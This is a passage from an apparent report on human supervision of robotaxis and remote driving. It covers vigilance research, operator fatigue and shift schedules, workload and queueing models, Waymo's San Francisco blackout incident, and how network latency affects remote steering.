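| None | 84% | 16% |
| The observer wants stronger evidence | 69% | 7% |
| Signals become harder to tell apart | 69% | 16% |
| The observer stops looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The loss of detections is identical in the last three rows, and only the false alarms differ. The remedies also differ, since feedback might correct an over-strict criterion, while an observer who has stopped looking needs an interruption. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces six decades of argument over which of these happens. Most studies find that observers become stricter. Evidence for a loss of sensitivity is weaker than it once seemed, partly because many tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. The false-alarm rate can then hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss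 of sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for inattention, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

Researchers disagree about whether these findings apply to real work. Klein and Feltmate complain of "a degree of unreality" in much of the research, since experimenters often design tasks to produce false alarms that real watchkeepers rarely make. Laboratory observers also have little at stake, and Lim and Dinges cite evidence that rewards can reverse the decline and that it is steeper in a clock test than in a driving simulator. According to an analysis of 30 experiments that Klein and Feltmate discuss, observers start by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Part of the decline would then come from newcomers adjusting to the task. Even so, an experienced operator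 who already expects almost no signals may show no decline during a shift and still miss as many as a laboratory observer does at the end of a session.

Real signals are much rarer than the clock test's one step in a hundred, which should make operators miss more of them. An evaluator can reasonably assume that detection declines over time and that interruptions help, but not use Mackworth's percentages. The clock test fits backup drivers and fleet monitors much better than agents who wait for help requests.

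### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car occurred at 9:58 p.m. in Tempe, Arizona, when a modified Volvo running software developed by Uber struck a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and override the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, adopted in November 2019, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

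Habits learned on earlier drives are a likelier explanation for the crash than the long, uneventful monitoring it is often used to illustrate. People who repeatedly watch a machine perform well learn to check it less, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The timing only partly fits an effect of long monitoring, because the software had been driving for about 19 minutes and Mackworth's observers did best in their first half hour. The operator was also looking at her phone throughout the trip, so her attention didn't run down during it. The investigators ruled out fatigue, in the sense of a lack of sleep, as a factor.

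The agency found that the contributing causes included Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency, its ineffective oversight of operators and its inadequate risk assessment. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. No limit on hours would have prevented the crash, since the operator was neither short of sleep nor late in a long shift. A second person in the car, or a supervisor who regularly checked the cabin video, might have prevented it.

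Experiments on drivers in automated cars suggest that passive fatigue and sleep loss reinforce each other. A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the proportion of time a person's eyelids are almost closed. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, a review, includes a simulator study by Arefnezhad and colleagues with 89 drivers, some of them after 16 hours awake or a night with four hours' sleep. Eyelid closure differed more between automated and manual driving when the drivers were tired than when they were rested. In another study, Wörle and colleagues had 61 drivers take over from automation and then drive manually on a monotonous road. Drivers who had just been asleep closed their eyes more than alert drivers did. Eyelid closure indicates drowsiness but doesn't show whether a driver will make a mistake.

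Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, had 30 people remotely control pairs of robot arms while software estimated their condition from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. The software added the estimated probabilities of fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness, and took over part of the task when the sum stayed high for a second. This raised the share of "productive" states by up to 39.7% compared with unaided control, but task performance stayed about the same. Because the trigger combines fatigue with three other states, the experiment can't show how many errors fatigue alone causes.

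### Predicting fatigue from a roster

Airlines, railways and armed forces use biomathematical fatigue models to compare work schedules before anyone works them. Most descend from the two-process model of sleep. One process is sleep pressure, which rises quickly after waking and then levels off, and falls again during sleep. The other is the body clock, a wave that repeats every 24 hours. In a simple version, predicted sleepiness after h hours awake is

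1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−h/18) − C,

where S₀ is the sleep pressure left on waking and C is the body clock's contribution to alertness at that hour. Suppose S₀ is 0.2, and C runs from +0.15 at 5 p.m. to −0.15 at 5 a.m.

| Time | Hours awake | Predicted sleepiness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m., after waking at 7 a.m. | 10 | 0.39 |
| 5 a.m., same person | 22 | 0.91 |
| 11 a.m., same person | 28 | 0.83 |
| 5 a.m., after waking at 3 p.m. | 14 | 0.78 |

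In the model, a person who stays up all night improves by late morning despite six more hours awake, as real subjects do. Sleeping in the afternoon before a night shift helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of the time of day. Modellers predict performance from sleepiness by fitting the curve to measured lapses or reaction times. Planners can then compare rosters, and a machine could in principle use the prediction when deciding whether to ask for help at a given time.

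The simple model has known flaws. It adds the two processes, but Lim and Dinges report that sleep pressure amplifies the night-time dip, so the real low points are deeper than the model predicts. It also treats one long sleep as almost fully making up for many short ones, which is why later versions add a slower process for accumulated sleep debt. The inputs can be wrong too, because a roster gives only hours of work, and hours of sleep have to be estimated from them. Eleven anaesthesiology residents whose schedule suggested they were rested, with ordinary hours and no recent night duty, fell asleep in an average of 6.7 minutes when tested during the day. After four days of extra sleep, they took 12 minutes.

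Individual differences are a bigger problem. Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) deprived 21 people of sleep on three occasions and found that stable differences between them accounted for 68% to 92% of the variation in impairment, depending on the measure. The same people did badly each time, whether or not they had slept well the week before. A model fitted to the average will therefore underestimate how competent some operators are when tired and dangerously overestimate others, unless it has data on each person.

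In a large study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, Hursh and colleagues (2006) tested a fatigue model against accidents, using the work histories of train crews. Accidents with human causes were about 65% more likely than chance when the model put crews in its worst range, while accidents with other causes showed no such pattern. This relationship supports using a model to rank schedules, but it is much too weak to predict whether a particular agent will answer the next question correctly.

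### Company schedules in 2026

Four of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed shift lengths or break rules. Aurora's details come from Interiano, and the other three companies gave theirs in their letters.

| Company | Shifts | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night; four shifts one week and three the next | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
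| May Mobility | Daytime, with 6 hours 55 minutes of work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch; more if a team lead agrees |
| Waymo | Nine hours, for example 5 a.m.–2 p.m., 1–10 p.m. or 9 p.m.–6 a.m. | Agents log out when they need to |

May Mobility's schedule looks the least tiring, mainly because nobody works at night. Its agents get breaks less often than the half hour Mackworth's results would suggest, but they approve plans as vehicles propose them, whereas Mackworth's subjects watched a pointer. Aurora's staff work the longest shifts but get the most days off, and average 42 hours a week. The company hasn't disclosed whether the same person switches between day and night shifts. Switching could affect fatigue more than the twelfth hour of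 a shift does, because the body clock takes days to adjust to night work and three or four shifts give it little time.

Waymo employs half its agents in the Philippines, where it is early afternoon when it is late evening in Arizona. It could staff much of the American night with people working during their own day. Its letter lists shift times but not which site each shift belongs to, so an outsider can't tell how many agents are working against their body clocks.

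Self-chosen breaks suit remote assistance because Waymo's system passes the work to someone else as soon as an agent logs out. But they depend on agents noticing their own fatigue. In a 37-hour test of military pilots, many believed that their worst performance had come earlier than it had. May Mobility's pre-shift questionnaire has the same weakness because it asks agents whether they are well rested, though managers there also assess each agent in person.

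Penalties may discourage honest answers about fatigue. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility calls its fatigue measures non-disciplinary. Tesla says in its letter that operators who report symptoms are excused from continuing to work, but that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. This gives an operator who has begun to nod off a reason not to report it.

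The companies give no error rates for these policies, so outsiders can't tell whether May Mobility's breaks work better than Waymo's, or whether Aurora's staff perform worse in their twelfth hour than in their second. The companies do collect much of the data needed to find out. Waymo measures each agent's correctness and handling time, May Mobility keeps a database of interactions, and Tesla audits randomly chosen help requests. An evaluator would need those results broken down by hour of shift, time of day and, ideally, hours since waking.

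A company would need a large audit to detect whether agents make more errors on long shifts. If agents get 0.5% of answers wrong on short shifts, and long shifts raise that rate by the 27% that Folkard and Tucker found for accidents, the company would need to check nearly 50,000 answers from each kind of shift to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Self-chosen breaks would complicate the comparison, because the agents who feel worst log out and the more alert ones answer late in the shift. The measured error rate would then be accurate for the service as Waymo runs it, but would understate how much fatigue affects an agent who keeps working.

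## Workload and the wait for a busy operator

Overloading an operator causes two separate problems. The operator gives each question less attention, which may make the answers worse and so lower operator reliability. Machines that need help also have to wait while the operator deals with others, which lowers operator availability even if the operator never makes a mistake. Fixing one problem can aggravate the other. For example, a company that presses its operators to answer faster will shorten the queue but probably cause more errors.

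### Workload and utilisation

Workload is how much a task demands of a person compared with what that person can give. Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent handling tasks. A company can calculate utilisation from its logs. For example, an agent who handles 60 questions in an hour, at 30 seconds each, has a utilisation of 50%. Logs don't record how hard the work felt, so researchers usually ask the operator.

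Most studies that ask operators to rate their own workload use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high score on any scale means more workload. In the original version, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload, and these choices set the weights for the final score. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average.

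Felt workload does not always fall when utilisation does. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people control a robot arm with a gamepad, either unaided or with software that could do much of the work. On a real arm, workload averaged 53.8 when people steered unaided. It fell to 36.2 when the software ran the arm and people took over when they chose to, which they did 44% of the time. In simulation, the software could also average its commands with the person's. People then had to steer only 47% of the time, but they reported a workload of 53, no lower than the 49 they reported when steering unaided. Zhou and colleagues think this was probably because the task required people to keep pushing against the software.

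NASA-TLX scores mean little in isolation, because two people may rate the same workload differently, so they work best for comparing conditions in the same people. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) had 13 people steer a simulated robot twice while solving puzzles, and let them revise their first ratings after the second run. A single rating at the end also covers the whole task, so it can't show when during a shift an operator was overloaded.

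### The 70% threshold

Many researchers expect operators to perform best at moderate utilisation, because idle operators lose concentration and overloaded ones miss things. They often cite Yerkes and Dodson, who found in 1908 that mice learned a difficult task fastest under electric shocks of medium strength. That result is weak evidence about human operators, so the claim needs support from experiments with them.

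The evidence is better for the busy end of the range. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles each. Performance fell significantly at 16, and they proposed that it declines once utilisation exceeds 70%. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful, because people with 16 missiles had more to keep track of as well as less spare time, and a slow operator will tend to have both high utilisation and poor results without one causing the other.

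An operator's workload depends on more than the number of machines. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) kept the number at four simulated drones per operator and varied how often plans changed and how much the software helped with decisions. A threshold expressed as a number of drones or missiles therefore can't transfer to another job, though one based on utilisation might.

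The predicted decline in performance is harder to find when workload is low. In one experiment, operators who supervised simulated vehicles on long missions with very little to do did not necessarily perform worse. They tended to find things to do, and their utilisation settled at a similar level whatever the mission demanded. Monotonous watching can still cause fatigue. A company could reasonably treat 70% utilisation as a warning level, but the evidence does not justify giving agents extra work just to keep them busy.

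### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it in 2003, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) sets out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

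If a delivery robot can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21. While the operator helps one robot, the other 20 run alone.

Measured values are usually lower. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes studies by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, a figure they expected to depend heavily on the task. Other experiments have reached eight to twelve. In a simulated search and rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Fan-out is the reciprocal of the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, so these robots took up about 43% and 60% respectively.

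The formula leaves out waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three sources of it. A machine waits while the operator works out the problem and enters a solution, which overlaps with interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with other machines, or wait for the operator to notice that anything has changed. Adding the waiting time (WT) that interaction time does not already include gives

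fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Suppose each delivery robot waits an average of 40 seconds in the queue, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to switch from the last robot's situation to this one's. Fan-out falls from 21 to 600/90 + 1, or about 7.7, even though the robots are as capable as before and the operator works as fast once started.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found a similar drop in a drone simulation. Including waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was going on. Capacity still fell by 36% when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, which should remove most of the queueing. A robotaxi's help request alerts the agent, so the wait for someone to notice should be shorter, but the agent still has to make sense of an unfamiliar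 street.

Sharing an operator can be worthwhile despite the waiting. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects aside to reach a target. With a five-minute limit per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time if run one by one, but only 25 minutes in groups of four. When the operator was shared, the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the person, planning took slightly longer, and fewer attempts succeeded.

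### One operator or a pool of 70

An operator who supervises as many machines as the fan-out formula allows has a utilisation of 100%. That works only if the machines ask for help at perfectly regular intervals. Real requests bunch together, so engineers often model supervision as a queue of tasks. In the simplest model, requests arrive independently at random, and handling times vary around an average of 30 seconds. For a single operator with utilisation ρ, the average wait before help begins is 30ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds. A pool of 70 operators who share one queue does far better at the same utilisation:

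| Utilisation | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | about 5 seconds |

Even when every operator in the pool is busy, one finishes a task roughly every half second. With a single operator, a car may have to wait for several tasks to finish one after another.

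Waymo uses a pool of about this size. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, it reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles, or at least 43 vehicles per agent. None of the other six companies gave a number. Waymo withheld its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, and dividing the two figures is only a rough substitute because not every vehicle is on the road at once. The figures are also dated, because Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

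Assuming a request takes 30 seconds to handle, each agent can answer two a minute and the pool can answer 140. If all 3,000 cars are driving and each sends one request an hour, the pool receives 50 requests a minute. Utilisation is then 36%, so a car would almost never wait. One agent for every 43 cars can therefore be enough on an ordinary day.

If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the pool needs 1,000/140, or about seven minutes, to answer them all, and 720 of the cars wait more than two minutes. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 50 a minute, the pool can clear only 90 of the backlog a minute, which takes 11 minutes. If the handling time also doubled to a minute, the pool could clear only 20 a minute, and the backlog would last 50 minutes.

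### Correlated requests

The pool's short waits depend on cars requesting help independently. If independent requests average 50 a minute, the number in any one minute typically varies by only about seven either way and would very rarely exceed 80, so staffing for 80 would seem generous. But one event can make many cars request the same help at once, and a larger fleet doesn't smooth out such a peak, because the peak grows with the fleet.

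An earthquake might knock out every traffic signal in a city where 500 of the 3,000 cars are driving. If each car there asks for confirmation after every two minutes of driving, the 500 cars would send 250 requests a minute without any waiting, far more than the operator pool can answer. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, with about 300 of the 500 cars stopped at any moment, each for about three minutes. Cars in other cities wait just as long if they share the queue, even though nothing unusual has happened there.

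One such hour a year would raise the yearly average number of requests by less than 0.1%. A company that sets staffing from averages, even separate ones for each city and hour, would hardly notice it. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to ensure adequate staffing. With this data it can forecast a busy Friday night, but not a substation fire.

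### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

The main record, and the source for the times of Waymo's actions below, is the company's January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator for robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026). The times of the emergency services' actions come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

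| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
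| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo's hotline for first responders about a car in the way of a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Some official and press accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled,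 nearly twice as many as were there.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, including one call of 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four. SFMTA thinks its counts are too low, because staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to record delays.

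### How much the surge explains

Waymo has given the same explanation throughout. Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) described a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog that slowed the company's answers. Waymo first claimed the number of stops was confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, then released it three weeks later. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that company representatives again named the surge as the main cause at a city hearing in March. SFCTA adds that they also blamed the surge for the slow hotline. But the hotline had already been slow on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response.

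The timing supports Waymo's account. Signals had been dark since noon, but widespread trouble began only when requests surged at about 5 p.m., so the dark signals can't be the whole cause. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings had no long stop. Waymo does not explain why requests rose at 5 p.m. The sun set a few minutes earlier, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret, but this is a guess.

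The surge can't account for everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge began. Waymo also notes that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour.

The number of crossings alone does not explain the wait. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had produced a request, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute. A pool of 70 agents who each took 30 seconds could have answered them, with some capacity left for other cities. Spread over the afternoon and evening, the same crossings come to about 11 a minute. Either the agents took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 could take these requests, or the cars sent many requests that the count of crossings doesn't capture. All three are plausible, because a chaotic intersection takes time to judge,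 Waymo assigns each request only to an agent with the right certification, and a car stuck in traffic may send another request.

A poor connection could have had the same effect. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's filing does not mention. From the street, a car whose request can't get through looks the same as one waiting for a busy agent. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its requests per minute, the number of agents on duty and their response times. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic or how many operators the company has for its fleet.

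A surge of requests was probably the main cause of the long stops that evening, but nobody outside Waymo can measure how much it contributed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Both contributed in a sense, because a cautious rule in the software created requests that the operation couldn't handle. The blocked cars also got in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case. Handling requests in order of arrival can therefore waste answers on cars that are still blocked.

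### Fewer questions or more agents

Most of the changes Waymo has described reduce the number of requests. The confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals, so they send fewer requests. Staff also receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. With such an alert, Waymo might have suspended service well before 5:55 p.m.

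Asking less often removes a human check, and Waymo has published no figures on how many mistakes those confirmations used to catch. The same tradeoff applied to the delivery robot, which did better crossing alone when its operator was overworked. Waiting several minutes for an answer can do more harm than the error it prevents, especially if the car is blocking an ambulance. The best rule may be to ask when agents are free and proceed when they are busy, and some planning models include the operator's availability for this reason.

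Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a form of triage for urgent problems, and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It gave no numbers for the extra staff. From July 2026, a California law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions, and the company supplied it in May, according to CPUC (2026).

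Zoox describes a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. The company says it monitors its operators' utilisation across centres in real time and, if necessary, will reduce the availability of its robotaxis, bring in more operators or transfer sessions to another centre. Having fewer robotaxis available reduces the number of requests, while extra operators take time to arrive and transfers depend on existing spare capacity elsewhere. Zoox did not disclose the level of utilisation at which it acts or how often it has done so.

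Reducing availability is also slow. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but cars already on the road have to finish their trips and return to their depots, and they may need help on the way. In San Francisco, reports of stopped cars peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

Suspending a robotaxi service works better before the trouble starts. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November 2026. Its cars caused some traffic backups during that week's flooding, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. On 23 November, with more storms on the way, the company paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. A company can do this ahead of storms because they are forecast, but it has no such warning of substation fires or earthquakes.

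## Delayed and unstable communication links

A rested operator with time to spare can still fail because of a bad connection to the vehicle. Five faults can affect this link.

| Fault | What happens | Harm to a remote driver | Harm to someone answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Signals take time to travel | Corrections come late | The scene may change before the answer arrives |
| Variation in latency (jitter) | The delay keeps changing | The driver can't learn how far ahead to steer | Jerky motion makes speeds hard to judge |
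| Packet loss | Small units of data arrive too late or never | Commands go missing and the picture breaks up | Parts of the scene freeze or vanish |
| Reduced video quality | Heavy compression blurs the picture | Lane edges and distances are harder to see | Faint details, such as signal lights, disappear |
| Loss of connection | Nothing gets through | The vehicle has no driver | The vehicle gets no answer |

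One fault can cause another, since resending lost packets adds latency and streaming software may lower the picture quality to keep the delay down. A packet that arrives too late is as useless as a lost one, so *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) counts a packet as delivered only if it arrives within 100 milliseconds. A frozen picture can be worse than a blank screen, because an operator may mistake it for a street where nothing is moving.

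The network causes only part of the delay. Cauchi and colleagues also measure "glass-to-glass" latency, the time from the camera lens to the operator's screen, which includes compressing and decoding the video. The vehicle's machinery can add more. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a road test in which the network and the steering system together sometimes took 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

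### Over-correction and move-and-wait

Steering is a feedback loop: the driver sees that the car is off course, turns the wheel, sees the result and adjusts. With a delay, the driver keeps correcting an error that earlier corrections have already fixed. Suppose a car is 100 cm to the right of its target, and every 0.3 seconds the remote driver corrects half of the error shown on the screen. The table gives the car's true position in centimetres, with negative numbers to the left of the target. The delay is the time between turning the wheel and seeing the result.

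| Time | No delay | 0.3-second delay | 0.6-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 s | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 s | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 s | 13 | −25 | −50 |
| 1.2 s | 6 | −25 | −75 |
| 1.5 s | 3 | −13 | −75 |
| 1.8 s | 2 | 0 | −50 |

With a 0.6-second delay, the car reaches the target after 0.6 seconds, but the screen still shows it 100 cm to the right, so the driver keeps steering left. A more forceful driver who removed 70% of the visible error with each correction would make every swing wider than the last. Removing 25% limits the overshoot to 14 cm, but the car takes about twice as long to reach the target. Real drivers learn to anticipate a steady delay, so they usually do better than this simple rule.

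Another solution is to make a small movement, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. William Ferrell described this move-and-wait strategy in the 1960s, after experiments in which people worked a remote manipulator with delays of a second or more. It prevents over-correction because the operator never reacts to an outdated picture. But each move adds at least one full delay, so 20 moves with a 0.6-second delay take at least 12 seconds longer. The machine must also be able to stop safely between moves, so the strategy suits a robot arm or a car edging around a barrier but not a car on a freeway. Tesla's speed limits for remote driving are low enough to allow the strategy. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph.

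Delay also lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. In 300 milliseconds a car travels 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and 8.3 metres at 100 km/h. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, calculates how much a remote driver must slow down to stop in the same distance as a driver in the car:

v = √(v₀² + a²L²) − aL,

where v₀ is the speed without delay, a is the braking rate and L is the total delay. For a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a delay of 300 milliseconds requires slowing to about 46 km/h. The formula assumes a constant delay and a driver who reacts as quickly as usual. If those assumptions hold, a small reduction in speed makes up for the longer stopping distance, and over-correction is the harder problem.

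### Experiments with remote drivers

Neumeier's thesis also reports an experiment that he and colleagues published in 2019. They had 28 people drive in a simulator with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Each person wove between pylons, followed a winding road and parked, with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds added in each direction. The equipment itself added about 67 milliseconds. The table gives median results.

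| Measure | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed between pylons | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Sharpest steering between pylons, as a share of the maximum | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Average speed on the winding road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Total workload rating | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 |

Even the shorter delay made people drive significantly more slowly and steer more sharply between the pylons. Only the longer delay clearly reduced their speed on the winding road, and neither delay significantly affected parking. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds is good enough for trained remote drivers, though the experiment did not compare trained and untrained drivers.

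Later accounts of this experiment can mislead because "300 milliseconds" may refer to either the shorter delay, measured as a round trip, or the longer delay, measured one way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the experiment as evidence that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The researchers measured speed, steering, lane position and workload, which indicate difficulty but do not give a crash rate.

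Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested seven constant delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Twenty people drove a simulated double lane change five times at each delay. Their average distance from the ideal path hardly changed up to 300 milliseconds, but it was about 60% greater at 500 milliseconds than with no delay, and nearly four times as great at 900 as with no delay. Lim and colleagues conclude that performance starts to decline between 300 and 400 milliseconds, but the difference between 0 and 400 was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a decline is firm only from 500.

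At the longest delays people drove faster, apparently because they had given up on control and just wanted to finish. Some went so far off the track that they missed the cones, so the count of cones hit made their driving look better than it was. An evaluator who looked only at completion times would conclude that delay helps. Experienced drivers coped with the longest delays no better than others.

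Real links often have delay and poor video at the same time. In *Driving Through the Network* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer had 25 people drive a simulated route with 100 or 300 milliseconds of extra delay and either moderately or heavily compressed video. With the longer delay, drivers reversed their steering more often, which is consistent with over-correction. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. The simulator already took about 413 milliseconds to display the effect of a steering movement, so even the best condition had more delay than the level at which Neumeier's drivers began to struggle, and the experiment can't show where the harm begins. Its evidence of physical strain is also doubtful, because the results table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising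 with delay, when one should fall as the other rises.

These experiments support keeping total loop delay below roughly 300 milliseconds for demanding steering, but the effect of delay depends on the manoeuvre, so they don't establish 300 milliseconds as a boundary between safe and dangerous. All three used simulators and mostly young drivers with no professional experience of remote driving. These drivers might do worse than trained staff, but they also had no risk of hitting real pedestrians.

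### Constant and varying delay

Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people coped better with a small, steady delay than with one that varied a lot. This is plausible because a driver can learn to turn early by a fixed time to offset a steady delay, but can't plan for one that changes from 100 milliseconds at one bend to 500 at the next.

Neumeier's experiment did not confirm that varying delay impairs driving more than constant delay. On an additional track, the delay in each direction varied from section to section between 0 and 250 milliseconds. Drivers strayed further from their average line than with no delay, but not significantly further than with constant delay. They rated the workload at 10, between their ratings for the shorter and longer constant delays. The comparison is weak because the track with varying delay had a different layout and people drove it much faster,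 at a median of 53 km/h. Warning operators about changes in delay may help. In the simulator study *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), people who noticed an unannounced change in latency seemed more frustrated, although the researchers judged their driving good enough.

Engineers can make a varying delay constant by holding early packets in a buffer. If packets take between 80 and 200 milliseconds, releasing each one 200 milliseconds after the vehicle sent it removes the variation but delays every packet as much as the slowest. A shorter buffer reduces the delay but treats the slowest packets as lost. The right length depends on whether variation or delay does more harm, which the experiments have not settled.

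### Tests on mobile networks

Public mobile networks mainly serve people who download, whereas a remotely operated vehicle mostly uploads. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested the three major US networks from a moving vehicle in Minneapolis. Average download speeds ranged from 263 to 570 megabits per second, but average upload speeds ranged from only 47 to 78. One camera needs about 8 megabits per second, so a single video stream usually fits. Adding three more cameras and the raw data from a laser scanner brings the total to 309 megabits per second, far too much to upload without heavy compression.

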